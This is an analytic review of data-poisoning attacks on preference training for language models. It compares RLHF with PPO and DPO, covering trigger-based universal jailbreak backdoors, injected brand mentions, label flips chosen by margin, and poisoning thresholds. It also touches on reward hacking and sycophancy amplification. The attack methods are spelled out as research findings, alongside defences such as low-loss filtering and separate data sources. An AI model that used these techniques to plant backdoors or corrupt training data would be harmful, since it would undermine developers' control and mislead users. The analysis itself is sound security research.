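Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may resist malicious labels because it already tolerates frequent disagreement among human annotators about which response is better. They ran no experiment to isolate this effect, and their reward-model results count against it. If tolerance of wrong labels were the main protection, it should have protected the reward model, the only part of the pipeline that trains on the labels during RLHF. It could not do so here because every comparison with the trigger had a flipped label, so there were no correct labels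 to offset the wrong ones.

### Lowering the threshold

When Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for two epochs (two passes over the prompts), the attack succeeded at a poisoning rate of 3%. Some of the resistance at that rate therefore only delayed the attack. A developer who trains longer to get more out of a reward model also gives the attack more time to take effect.

The resulting backdoor was weaker than the one from a single epoch at 5%, even though the policy was trained on more triggered prompts, about 2,550 compared with 2,130. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts used to train the policy. That doesn't quite follow, because the reward models also differed. The one trained at 3% still matched human preferences on 38.2% of triggered pairs, ten points more than the one trained at 5%. Training several policies against one reward model,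 each with a different share of triggered prompts, would separate the effect of that share from the effect of the reward model.

The attack also worked when 3% of the dataset was poisoned and all the poisoned prompts concerned one topic, murder. The backdoor succeeded on most requests about murder but had limited success on other topics. The poison made up much more than 3% of the conversations about murder. A narrow attack therefore needs less poisoned data, but this does not lower the threshold for a universal one.

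Poisoning selected comparisons instead of random ones made little difference to the reward model. The attacker used a clean reward model to find the pairs with the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful response, and poisoned only those. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, selection made the attack less effective, with accuracy on triggered pairs at 49.1% for selected poison and 42.5% for random poison. At 3% selection made it more effective, at 29.0% against 38.2%, and at the other rates the two were within 1.5 points. The table gives a single figure for each setting, so the gap at 3% could be chance. The 13B model reached 29.5% at that rate with random poison. Rando and Tramèr also ran PPO on selected poison at 3%, but they discuss only the result for the other selection strategy, single-topic poisoning.

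Model size made no clear difference either. The 7B and 13B policies both changed at 5% poisoning, though both trained against 7B reward models. The experiment can't show what happens with a larger reward model, or with policies as large as those companies now deploy.

### PPO can also spread the behaviour

Removing PPO eliminated the universal backdoor in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, though it should have strengthened the attack if PPO were purely a filter. They trained 7B models with SFT alone on the datasets with 5% and 10% poison, where the full pipeline had produced a backdoor. These models did not carry the harmful behaviour over to unseen prompts and topics, but the policies trained with PPO did.

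At low poisoning rates, PPO seems not to pass the reward model's corruption on to the policy, but at high rates it seems to extend the attacker's behaviour well beyond the prompts the attacker wrote. A likely reason is that the reward model has learned a general rule about the trigger and applies it to whatever the policy writes, whereas SFT has no such rule.

More recent evidence suggests that SFT failed partly because of the data. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 90 of the 24,500 examples in an SFT dataset, or 2% of its refusals, and the trigger then worked on more than 90% of held-out harmful questions. They had replaced each refusal with a response that plainly complied. Rando and Tramèr could only mark the worse of two existing replies as preferred, and in Anthropic's data the worse reply is often fairly mild. SFT can therefore learn a universal backdoor if the examples are explicit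 enough, and it differs most from PPO when the poison is vague.

### Conditions behind the 5% threshold

Some experimental conditions favoured the attacker. Rando and Tramèr stress that they assumed the reward model and PPO used the same prompts and that nobody checked for malicious labels. They also note that a developer could stop a lone attacker by having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the responses. Screening out harmful text would not work, since these datasets are supposed to contain harmful requests.

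Another limitation could make the attack look either weaker or stronger than it would be in practice. The stored responses came from Anthropic's models, so the reward model learned from text that a Llama 2 policy might never have written. Companies often collect comparisons of their own model's answers, and Rando and Tramèr warn that the attack might behave differently in that setting. Corruption might pass to the policy more easily if the reward model had learned it from answers like the policy's own. The attacker could also look for prompts that already tended to make that model misbehave.

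PPO was sensitive to many settings, and the model sometimes collapsed into producing useless text. Rando and Tramèr added examples of such text to the reward model's training data as rejected responses, and tuned the KL penalty and the length of training. With different settings, the threshold might well have been higher or lower than 5%.

A separate experiment from the same period found a similar gap between the reward model and the policy. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make the original LLaMA 7B write longer answers to questions beginning with "How", the trigger. After SFT on clean data, they flipped preference labels in favour of longer responses. When they chose the flips at random from the suitable comparisons, the reward model preferred the longer response in 59% of triggered test pairs, up from 33%. Yet the policy's average answer to triggered questions grew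 only from 65 tokens to 67.

Choosing the flips by difference in length, after excluding pairs that the clean reward model scored very differently, raised the reward model's figure only slightly further, to 65%. But the policy's triggered answers grew to 81 tokens. Selection mattered far more here than it had for Rando and Tramèr's reward models, and most of its benefit appeared only after PPO.

In a version without a trigger, Wang and colleagues varied the number of epochs in each training stage. The reward model trained for one epoch favoured long answers most strongly, yet it led to the policy with the shortest answers of the three they compared. Running PPO for more epochs made the attack stronger, as it had for the universal jailbreak. A reward model's accuracy on stored pairs is evidently a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

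The threshold also depends on the model that PPO starts from. Rando and Tramèr had already trained their policies to imitate some of the poisoned responses during SFT, which may have made harmful answers to triggered prompts more common before PPO began. They state that the attack also works after clean SFT but give no figures. Sanderson and colleagues, who used the same comparison data in 2026, found that poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

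## The case that the reward-model route amplifies poison

If an attacker's poisoned comparisons make the reward model score some kinds of response too highly, each round of training pushes the policy towards those kinds of response, including on prompts outside the poisoned data. A small amount of poisoned data could therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

The main evidence comes from *Best-of-Venom*, in which Baumgärtner and colleagues used best-of-n training to make a policy mention a chosen company or group. In their most successful runs, the share of answers containing the mention rose from roughly one in ten to nearly all.

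### Injecting a name

The researchers chose six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to produce favourable mentions of each in some runs and unfavourable mentions in others. They ran 24 attacks in all across two public datasets. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which comes from Reddit, has 349,000 comparisons, and Helpful-base, a part of Anthropic's data, has 44,000.

Many of the injected comparisons ranked a wanted response above a rejected one. The rest trained the reward model to distinguish slant by ranking mentions with the opposite slant below either the wanted responses or the original rejected ones. SHP received 3,500 injected pairs, equal to 1% of its size, and helpful-base received 2,000, equal to 4.6% of its size.

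Those percentages exclude the poison in the SFT data. Developers often reuse preferred responses for SFT, so Baumgärtner and colleagues put the wanted responses there too. SFT on SHP used only the top-voted response to each of 39,000 prompts, and the 2,000 wanted responses made up 5.1% of the examples. On helpful-base, they made up 2.3%.

They then tested the reward model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's FLAN-T5, on a type of pair that was not in its training data. Each pair contained a wanted response and the response that people had originally preferred. The table shows how often the reward model chose the wanted response, averaged over the six targets.

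| Dataset and slant | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-base, favourable | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Helpful-base, unfavourable | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP, favourable | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP, unfavourable | 67.4% | 88.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so the usual test would not have exposed the attack. The poison accounts for less of the SHP results than it appears to, because the clean model already chose the wanted responses in about two thirds of pairs. On helpful-base, the wanted responses tended to be longer than the originals, and always picking the longer response would have selected them 77% of the time. The reward model may therefore have partly learned to prefer longer responses on that dataset.

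The learned rule was also broader than the attacker needed. When the researchers replaced the target with a similar name, such as Pepsi instead of Coca-Cola, the poisoned helpful-base models still chose the altered response in 64% of pairs. Without the comparisons about slant, the reward models learned to reward the name alone, and ranked even mentions with the wrong slant above the original preferred response at least about 98% of the time.

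### One rare response among 32

The following arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't come from the paper. Suppose the policy writes the wanted kind of response with probability q, and the poisoned reward model always gives it the highest score. Best-of-32 then selects it unless it is missing from all 32 samples, which gives a probability of

1 − (1 − q)³²

For small q this is about 32q. If fine-tuning reproduces the selected responses perfectly, the result becomes q for the next round. If q starts at 0.01%, it rises to 0.3% after one round, 10% after two and 96% after three. If q starts at zero, it stays at zero.

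A real reward model ranks less reliably. If the scores of wanted and ordinary responses follow bell curves with the same spread, a wanted response that beats an ordinary one in 95% of pairs ranks first against 31 ordinary responses about 60% of the time. One that wins 80% of pairs ranks first only about 22% of the time. These win rates roughly match the paper's helpful-base averages for favourable and unfavourable mentions, although those averages come from comparisons with responses that people had preferred, not with the policy's own samples. A rare response's share would then grow at most about 19-fold per round for favourable mentions and sevenfold for unfavourable ones.

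### Growth over three rounds

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 policy and reported the share of test prompts whose top-ranked response mentioned the target with the intended slant. They counted an attack as successful if that share kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual targets.

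| Dataset and slant | After SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-base, favourable | 10% | 57% | 95% | Nearly 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Helpful-base, unfavourable | 1% | 5% | 16% | 33% | 4 of 6 |
| SHP, favourable | 19% | 64% | 70% | 71% | 5 of 6 |
| SHP, unfavourable | 6% | 11% | 12% | 13% | 3 of 6 |

Each round's top-ranked responses train the policy for the next, so the selection formula applies directly to these shares. The shares grew much more slowly than the formula predicts for perfect selection. Unfavourable mentions of Shell on helpful-base, which started at 1.5%, would have reached 38% after one round and almost 100% after two, but the measured shares after successive rounds were 5%, 19% and 52%.

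The averages combine very different results for different targets. Favourable mentions of Pfizer on SHP rose from 30% to 96% in a single round, while those of Coca-Cola rose from 3% to 6% over three. Unfavourable mentions of Pfizer on helpful-base began and ended at 0.6%. In three of the unfavourable attacks on SHP, the rate of such mentions fell, so training against a poisoned reward model doesn't always strengthen the attacker's pattern. Other policies named the target in almost every answer, however irrelevant it was to the prompt. Baumgärtner and colleagues concede that this is too aggressive for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed.

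Attacks generally failed when the reward model scored the wanted response above the original preferred one in fewer than 82.8% of pairs. The exception was the unfavourable attack on Coca-Cola on helpful-base, which ended at 11.2% although the reward model's rate was only 71.4%. Every attack that started above 5.3% after SFT succeeded. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer from this that an attacker who can poison only the reward model probably needs a target that the clean policy already mentions more than 5.3% of the time. But six of their 18 successful attacks started at 3.1% or below, so an attack can succeed without starting above 5.3%.

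To separate the effects of the poisoned SFT data and the poisoned reward model, Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model re-rank the poisoned policies' responses. After SFT and the first round, the clean model seldom picked the responses the attacker wanted, even though the samples included them and the poisoned model did pick them. It picked them often only once most of the samples contained the mention. The poisoned SFT data seems to have supplied the first examples, and the poisoned reward model then made them common. They therefore recommend drawing SFT data and reward-model data from different sources.

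The researchers did not fine-tune the policy on the clean model's choices, so they simulated only one step of that defence. They also did not train a policy with clean SFT data against a poisoned reward model, which would have shown how much the poisoned reward model alone affects the policy.

### Longer answers from flipped labels

The length-poisoning experiments by Wang and colleagues fill the second gap because their SFT data was clean, so the poison could reach the policy only through the reward model. Besides the attack on questions beginning with "How", the team tried to lengthen answers to every prompt. They flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset to favour the longer response and trained LLaMA 7B with PPO.

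| Training data | Test pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer response | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.5% | 63 tokens |
| 5% random flips among suitable pairs | 46.1% | 74 tokens |
| 5% selected flips | 50.2% | 86 tokens |

With selected flips, the reward model went from a mild preference for short responses to almost no preference, yet the policy's answers became 36% longer. A reward model can therefore look nearly neutral about length and still train a noticeably wordier policy, although we can't tell exactly how much PPO amplified the change because the two measures have no common unit. In another run, Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in favour of responses with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's responses was 76.3%, against 1.7% for a policy trained on clean comparisons.

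Including pairs whose two responses the clean reward model scored very differently lengthened answers to 116 tokens, but it also raised the rate of harmful answers from 9.9% to 16.7%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to accept a weaker effect.

The same study also partly supports the filter view. At a poisoning rate of 1%, neither random nor selected flips made answers longer. Selected flips did so only at rates of 3% or higher. Wang and colleagues consider their attack weaker because it can't directly affect the reinforcement-learning stage.

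### Over-optimizing the reward

Training hard against an imperfect reward can damage a policy even when nobody has tampered with the data. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that too much optimization against one reward model eventually lowers the policy's score on a stronger one, with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Poisoning gives an attacker some influence over which reward-model error the policy exploits.

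One problem is that the reward model learns from the SFT model's responses, while the policy keeps changing. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard training no longer gives a consistent estimate of the reward after the first policy update. Even unlimited comparisons might not lead to the best policy.

A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extends the selection arithmetic to any behaviour and any reward model. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than this one. Selecting the best of N samples changes the behaviour's frequency by

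N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's responses. For large N, U^(N−1) is close to zero except at the very top of the ranking, so selection favours whatever is overrepresented there. If the behaviour fills exactly the top share q, the new frequency is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as before. If the policy always or never shows the behaviour, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

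The theorem takes the reward as given, so it applies whether the labels were careless or malicious. Shapira and colleagues tested it on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they used public reward models to score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30% to 40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. Optimization amplified the reward model's correct preferences as well as its errors, which may explain why a poisoned policy can still perform well on ordinary prompts.

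*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) found weaker transmission. Researchers planted a preference for a marker behaviour when a document contained a trigger. The reward models' bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the corresponding signal in the trained policies was only about 0.08 and 0.12. The paper calls reinforcement learning a "lossy transmission channel" that passed on 17% to 23% of the bias. Reward scores have no natural scale, so these percentages need some caution, but the attenuation is evidence against the amplification view.

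Policies do not always learn to exploit a planted bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately biased a language model used as the judge. On both datasets tested, policies learned to exploit biases towards certain words and towards self-praise. They did not learn to exploit a bias about tone on one dataset or a bias about format on the other, perhaps because they rarely produced the relevant behaviour to begin with. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how distorted human judgements could pass through both stages of RLHF, but notes that the size of the effect in deployed systems has not been measured.

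### DPO over-optimizes too

One objection is that DPO has the same weakness. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the policies moved away from the reference policy, the summaries first improved and then got worse. When the penalty for moving away was weak, the policies were at their best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data.

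They also borrowed a curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to ordinary RLHF,

quality = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and a and b are fitted constants. It described the direct methods well too, with GPT-4 win rates in place of reward scores. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, was less prone to the decline.

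But the cause may be different. DPO's loss constrains only the margins in the dataset, and many policies can have the same margins. Suppose one label prefers the warm reply to the nervous speaker and a second label, perhaps a flipped one, prefers the blunt reply. If the reference policy gives both replies the same probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy also gives them equal probability. The trained policy could split its answers evenly between them, or give almost all the probability to a third reply that nobody judged. In a small simulation, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

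That kind of drift doesn't necessarily help an attacker, because nothing directs it towards the attacker's goal. A simple pattern in the labels is more useful. The same study found that DPO policies extrapolated from response length, and that smaller models did so more strongly. Kusaka and colleagues measured a 55% increase in length after poisoning DPO, and Wang and colleagues obtained a 36% increase with PPO, but the models and datasets differ too much to compare these figures directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes harm from aggressive optimization in both PPO-based RLHF and direct methods.

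The amplification argument therefore can't depend on over-optimization alone. Ordinary DPO lacks the repeated selection that drove the growth in *Best-of-Venom*, where a poisoned preference led to new samples that training then rewarded again.

That difference shrinks if developers build new training data from the model's own outputs. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental case in its deployed models. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same task that didn't. The habit spread to answers without that personality, and OpenAI later found many such mentions in the SFT data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI traced the cause. OpenAI warns that preference data can pass on a habit in the same way. *Alignment Tampering*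 (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which the comparisons came from the model's own responses. PPO and DPO both amplified a planted bias until it appeared in nearly every answer.

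## The case that DPO is easier to poison

In a 2024 preprint, published in 2025 at the AI conference AAAI, Pathmanathan and colleagues report that an attacker can poison DPO with 0.5% of the comparisons, whereas PPO requires at least 4%. The result fits a simple argument against DPO, that every false label acts directly on the policy because there is no reward model. Their experiments show convincingly that an attacker who carefully selects which comparisons to poison needs far fewer of them against DPO, but the evidence that PPO would withstand the same attack is much weaker.

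### Random and selected flips

The experiment repeats Rando and Tramèr's triggered attack on the same harmless-base data, so 0.5% is again about 212 comparisons. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, open models from 2023 and 2024, first with SFT and then with DPO at β = 0.1. They used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full training because it leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones.

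In some runs, the attacker flipped randomly chosen comparisons. In others, the attacker first trained a DPO policy on the clean data, computed each comparison's implicit-reward margin under that policy, and flipped those with the largest margins.

Each model answered 200 test prompts after five epochs of training. The table gives GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 (firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the gap in clean reward score, which is larger when the trigger did more harm.

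| Model and measure | Flips | 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Random | 2.26 | 2.20 | 3.43 | 2.93 |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | Selected | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.32 |
| Llama 2, reward gap | Random | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Llama 2, reward gap | Selected | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Mistral, reward gap | Random | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Mistral, reward gap | Selected | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 | 6.85 |
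| Gemma, reward gap | Random | −0.12 | 1.80 | 5.25 | 6.27 |
| Gemma, reward gap | Selected | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.98 | 7.23 |

The headline claim comes from Llama 2, where flipping a selected 0.5% of comparisons produced the same GPT-4 rating as flipping a random 4%. On Mistral and Gemma, flipping a selected 0.5% had about half the effect of flipping a random 4%, and the attacker had to flip a selected 1% to match or nearly match that effect. At 0.1%, or about 43 comparisons, selection made no difference on Llama 2.

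GPT-4's ratings are somewhat noisy. With random flips, the average fell from 3.43 to 2.93 as the poisoning rate rose from 4% to 5%, even though the reward gap grew. Noise of that size can't explain the 1.16 difference between random and selected flips at 0.5%. The average also doesn't show how often the attack worked, since a model that complied fully with half the requests and stayed cautious on the rest would score about 3.5.

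On two of the three models, the 0.5% poisoning rate worked only with long training. After two epochs, Llama 2's rating was 2.09 with selected flips and 1.99 with random ones, and the rating with selected flips rose to 3.42 over the next three epochs. Mistral's gap after two epochs was 0.29 with selected flips and 0.35 with random ones, so selection had not helped. Only Gemma was clearly affected by then, at 2.65. Rando and Tramèr's standard PPO runs lasted one epoch, so the headline comparison is between five epochs of DPO and one of PPO.

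On Llama 2, DPO was more vulnerable at low β than at higher β, at both 4% and 5% poisoning. This is little evidence of which pipeline is safer, because the theory predicts the same effect for reward-model RLHF.

Without a trigger, the attack required far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%, and even random flips with a trigger were more effective than selected flips without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical. The 0.5% figure therefore applies only to attackers who can alter prompts as well as labels.

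### Why large margins make good targets

At the start of DPO training every margin is zero, so the loss pushes equally hard on the margin of every flipped comparison, including those an attacker selected. The advantage of selected flips must come from how they change the model's behaviour on other prompts.

The log-linear policies discussed earlier make this precise. Let u = θ_clean − θ_ref be the change in the weights that clean training produces, and let Δψ_i be the preferred response's features minus the rejected one's in comparison i. The comparison's margin under the clean policy is

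m_i = β · Δψ_i · u

Flipping the label of comparison i shifts the gradient by βΔψ_i. The dot product of that shift with u is βΔψ_i · u, which equals the margin m_i, so ranking comparisons by margin also ranks the flips by how strongly each pushes training against what the model learned from the clean data. The identity is exact only when the features are fixed, but it suggests why such a simple rule works.

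Many pairs in harmless-base probably contain two replies that differ little in harmfulness. Reversing such a pair teaches the model almost nothing about whether to refuse. A pair with a clear refusal and a direct answer to a harmful request is much more informative, and a policy trained on clean data should give it a large margin.

The same arithmetic may explain the result without a trigger. At the start of training, each clean comparison pushes the weights along u in proportion to its margin, and each flipped one pushes them the opposite way, also in proportion to its margin. The pushes cancel when the flipped comparisons account for half the total margin. Random flips reach that point when they cover half the dataset, but flipping the comparisons with the largest margins reaches it at 25% if that quarter holds half the total margin. Pathmanathan and colleagues do not report how the margins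 were distributed, so this is only a plausible account of their figures.

The team also ranked comparisons by how closely their gradients aligned with the dataset's average gradient. This more elaborate method beat random selection but not selection by margin. When they used it on Mistral to narrow down a pool of high-margin comparisons, the reward gap fell from 1.62 to 0.55 at 0.5% and from 4.57 to 2.82 at 1%.

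A likely reason is that the gradients were measured after clean training. Each comparison's gradient is scaled by 1 − P, which by then is close to zero when the margin is large. The gradient ranking may therefore pass over the comparisons that make the best targets. Spreading the flips evenly across topics also made little difference.

### What the attacker needs to know

The attacker needs a policy trained on the clean comparisons to select by margin. Anyone with enough computing power can train one if both the dataset and the starting model are public. An annotator working on a company's private data usually can't, and can flip only the comparisons they are assigned.

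An annotator who handles one fortieth of the dataset could poison 0.5% of it by flipping a fifth of their own comparisons, but these would not be the 0.5% with the largest margins in the whole dataset. Only an attacker who can edit the entire dataset can freely choose those, and that attacker could often flip more than 0.5% anyway. Selecting comparisons by margin would mainly help them make fewer changes, which may attract less attention.

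The best comparisons to poison also depend on the model. Pathmanathan and colleagues looked at the comparisons that ranked highest for each of the three models and found almost no overlap between Llama 2 and the other two. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 of 212 comparisons, where chance would give about one. An attacker who doesn't know which model a developer will train therefore can't be sure of picking the best comparisons for it. But these overlap figures may understate how well an attack would transfer, because a comparison in the top 0.5% for one model could still be in the top 5% for another.

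Selecting which comparisons to flip can also make the poison easier to find. In a Mistral model trained with 5% of comparisons poisoned, the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss included about 60% of the selected flips but few of the random ones. Discarding the comparisons with the highest loss, a more familiar defence, missed most of the poison whether the flips were selected or random. To find the selected flips, a developer would have to know to check the comparisons with the lowest loss.

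### Does the difference come from DPO?

When attackers choose comparisons at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues find DPO no easier to poison than PPO. A triggered attack on either method requires poisoning about 4% to 5% of the comparisons. The threshold for Gemma may be lower, because its reward gap was already 5.25 at 4% and the researchers tested no rate between 1% and 4%.

The paper's one direct comparison used 10% random poison and β = 0.1. It trained the reward model for one epoch and ran PPO for another, so DPO got two epochs to match. The poison had similar effects on the two policies. But 10% is well above the rate at which either attack starts to work, so this test could easily miss a difference between those rates.

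Rando and Tramèr got the 4% figure for PPO by poisoning examples at random. The case that DPO is intrinsically easier to poison therefore depends on whether poisoning selected examples fails against PPO. A similar selection rule made little difference to the accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's reward models at most poisoning rates, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it from efficient attacks.

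In the linear case, however, selection by margin should work just as well against a reward model. The clean margin is φ · Δψ and a flip shifts the gradient by Δψ, so flipping the pairs with the largest margins again opposes clean training the most. If selection loses its advantage in reward-model RLHF, the cause must be how real reward models generalize or the step from the reward model to the policy.

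Accuracy may also be the wrong measure here, since a policy responds to the size of score differences, which accuracy ignores. If the flipped labels are concentrated on clear pairs, the reward model could score harmful answers much higher without misranking more pairs.

Selection did work against PPO in the length-poisoning experiments by Wang and colleagues, whose selection rule was tied directly to the behaviour they wanted.

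An equally informed version of the universal jailbreak attack would have to account for the policy as well as the reward model. It might favour prompts that the policy already answers harmfully on occasion, since PPO could reinforce those answers. Neither team tried this, and Pathmanathan and colleagues leave the search for such comparisons to future work. Their results establish that DPO has an effective selection rule that takes little computation, which matters to a developer choosing a method, but they are weak evidence that no such rule exists for PPO.

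### Evidence from other direct methods

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models from 2023 and 2024, mainly with DPO. In one set of attacks, they poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons to make models mention a chosen company or political subject when a short, ordinary sentence appeared at the end of the prompt. They had another language model work the name into the preferred response and left the rejected response unchanged. The SFT data stayed clean, so the poison could reach the policy only through the comparisons.

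The table shows five of the models. Each figure is how many percentage points more often the model mentioned the target on triggered prompts than a model trained on clean data did.

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 | 96 | 95 | 72 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 28 | 86 | 14 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 65 | 83 | 98 | 82 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

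The high figures support the view that DPO is vulnerable. Poisoned comparisons alone, at a rate of 3%, made Llama 2 7B mention Trump or Starbucks in nearly every answer when the trigger was present. Yet the same model hardly responded to the Tesla attack, and Yi 1.5 9B resisted all four attacks. The training method and poisoning rate were the same throughout, so a single poisoning threshold for DPO would be misleading. Model size doesn't explain these differences either. The larger Llama 2 model was much harder to poison than the smaller one, but among the Qwen 2.5 models the average effect was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters and 78 at 14 billion.

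The form of the poison may explain some of the weak results. A flipped label contradicts the clean comparisons, so its gradient grows as the model learns the clean preference. In these attacks, the response with the added name was usually the better one anyway, so the model could fit the label by learning to prefer good answers. The gradient towards the name would then shrink. Fu and colleagues do not test this explanation.

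The benchmark's results also show a log-linear relationship between the poisoning rate and the size of the effect. If the effect grows this smoothly, the lowest rate that counts as working depends on how large an effect the researcher requires. Besides DPO, the benchmark covers four other methods that train a policy directly on comparisons: IPO, rDPO, SimPO and SLiC-HF.

Attackers may not need to write the responses themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied users who can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. Such a user has to get the model to produce a false claim before voting for it. The team mostly used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single responses marked good or bad, but they report that the attack also works with DPO.

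To see how much a model could absorb, they first gave the attacker direct access to the training data. With 200 of 2,000 examples poisoned, Zephyr-7B, a chat model from 2023, chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and repeated it in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. These runs show that direct preference training can implant false beliefs, but without matching reward-model runs, they don't show whether PPO would resist them.

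In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) compared defences against random flips and against flips selected by margin. They used Llama 3.2 1B and took the margins from the reward model that had generated the labels, so their attacker didn't need to train a clean policy. Every method lost accuracy on clean test pairs as the poisoning rate rose. rDPO, which corrects for random label errors, did best against random flips, while their own method did best against selected flips at higher rates.

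Part of that method is a penalty on large positive margins. It adds ρ · max(M, 0) to the DPO loss for a comparison with margin M, where ρ is the share of label probability that an adversary might reverse. For ρ between 0 and 0.5, the lowest loss is at

M = log((1 − ρ)/ρ)

At ρ = 5% the target margin is 2.94. Standard DPO keeps widening the margin of a comparison that has only one label, whereas this version stops at the target. Jian and Yang suggest that the penalty helps by curbing overconfidence. The results are consistent with the idea that selected flips do a different kind of damage from random label noise, and that a defence against one may not be enough against the other.

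Selecting the most influential examples doesn't always bring a large gain. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on models that take both images and text, which makes tiny changes to training images and leaves the labels correct. Most of the effect came from the alterations themselves, and choosing the most influential altered images raised the attack success rate by 6 to 7 percentage points over choosing among them at random.

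### When a learned preference does not become text

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that a policy can learn the attacker's preference from DPO and still rarely write what the attacker wants. They wanted models to take a negative stance towards AI whenever a prompt was about AI, so the topic was the trigger. In each poisoned comparison, the preferred response took that stance, and the rejected one gave similar information without the negative stance.

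They poisoned 10% of the comparisons and ran one epoch of DPO on two models that had already been through SFT on Anthropic data.

| Measure | Pythia 2.8B, before | Pythia 2.8B, after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before | Qwen 2.5 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the attacker's response was more probable | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| Attack success on new prompts | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

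Both models learned to favour the attacker's response in almost every poisoned pair. Qwen learned this slightly better than Pythia, but its behaviour changed far less.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be DPO's loss, which depends on how the two responses' probabilities change relative to each other. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the rejected response less likely, even if the preferred one becomes less likely too.

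For illustration, suppose the reference policy gives the attacker's response a log-probability of −120 and the other response −100. After training, the values are −125 and −135. The attacker's response is now about 22,000 times as probable as the other one. At β = 0.1 the margin is

0.1 × [(−125 + 120) − (−135 + 100)] = 3.0

and the loss is only 0.05. But the model is also about 150 times less likely to write the attacker's response than it was before training. The lost probability has moved to responses that appear in neither half of the pair, which may or may not share the attacker's slant. A test that only asks which of the two responses is more probable would count this as a complete success.

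SFT doesn't allow this, because its loss falls only when the model makes the written response more probable. In the main experiments by Wu and colleagues, attacks on SFT succeeded 82% to 100% of the time with 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned. But those experiments used different models and tasks from the DPO test, and the team didn't run SFT on the DPO test's data. They also ran each configuration only once.

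The relative loss is only one possible explanation. The researchers measured the preference on training pairs but the behaviour on new prompts, so the models might have learned something that applied only to those pairs. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because the models saw each pair only once, and fitting nearly all of them so quickly suggests a shared pattern. Measuring the preference on new pairs would help to test this, as would tracking the probability of the attacker's response on its own. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap, given how much more effective the attack on Llama 2 became between its second and fifth epochs.

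Rando and Tramèr had found that a reward model's preferences could reverse without changing the policy's behaviour. The DPO result is similar, except that the preference and the behaviour belong to the same model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that a corrupted preference will affect the output.

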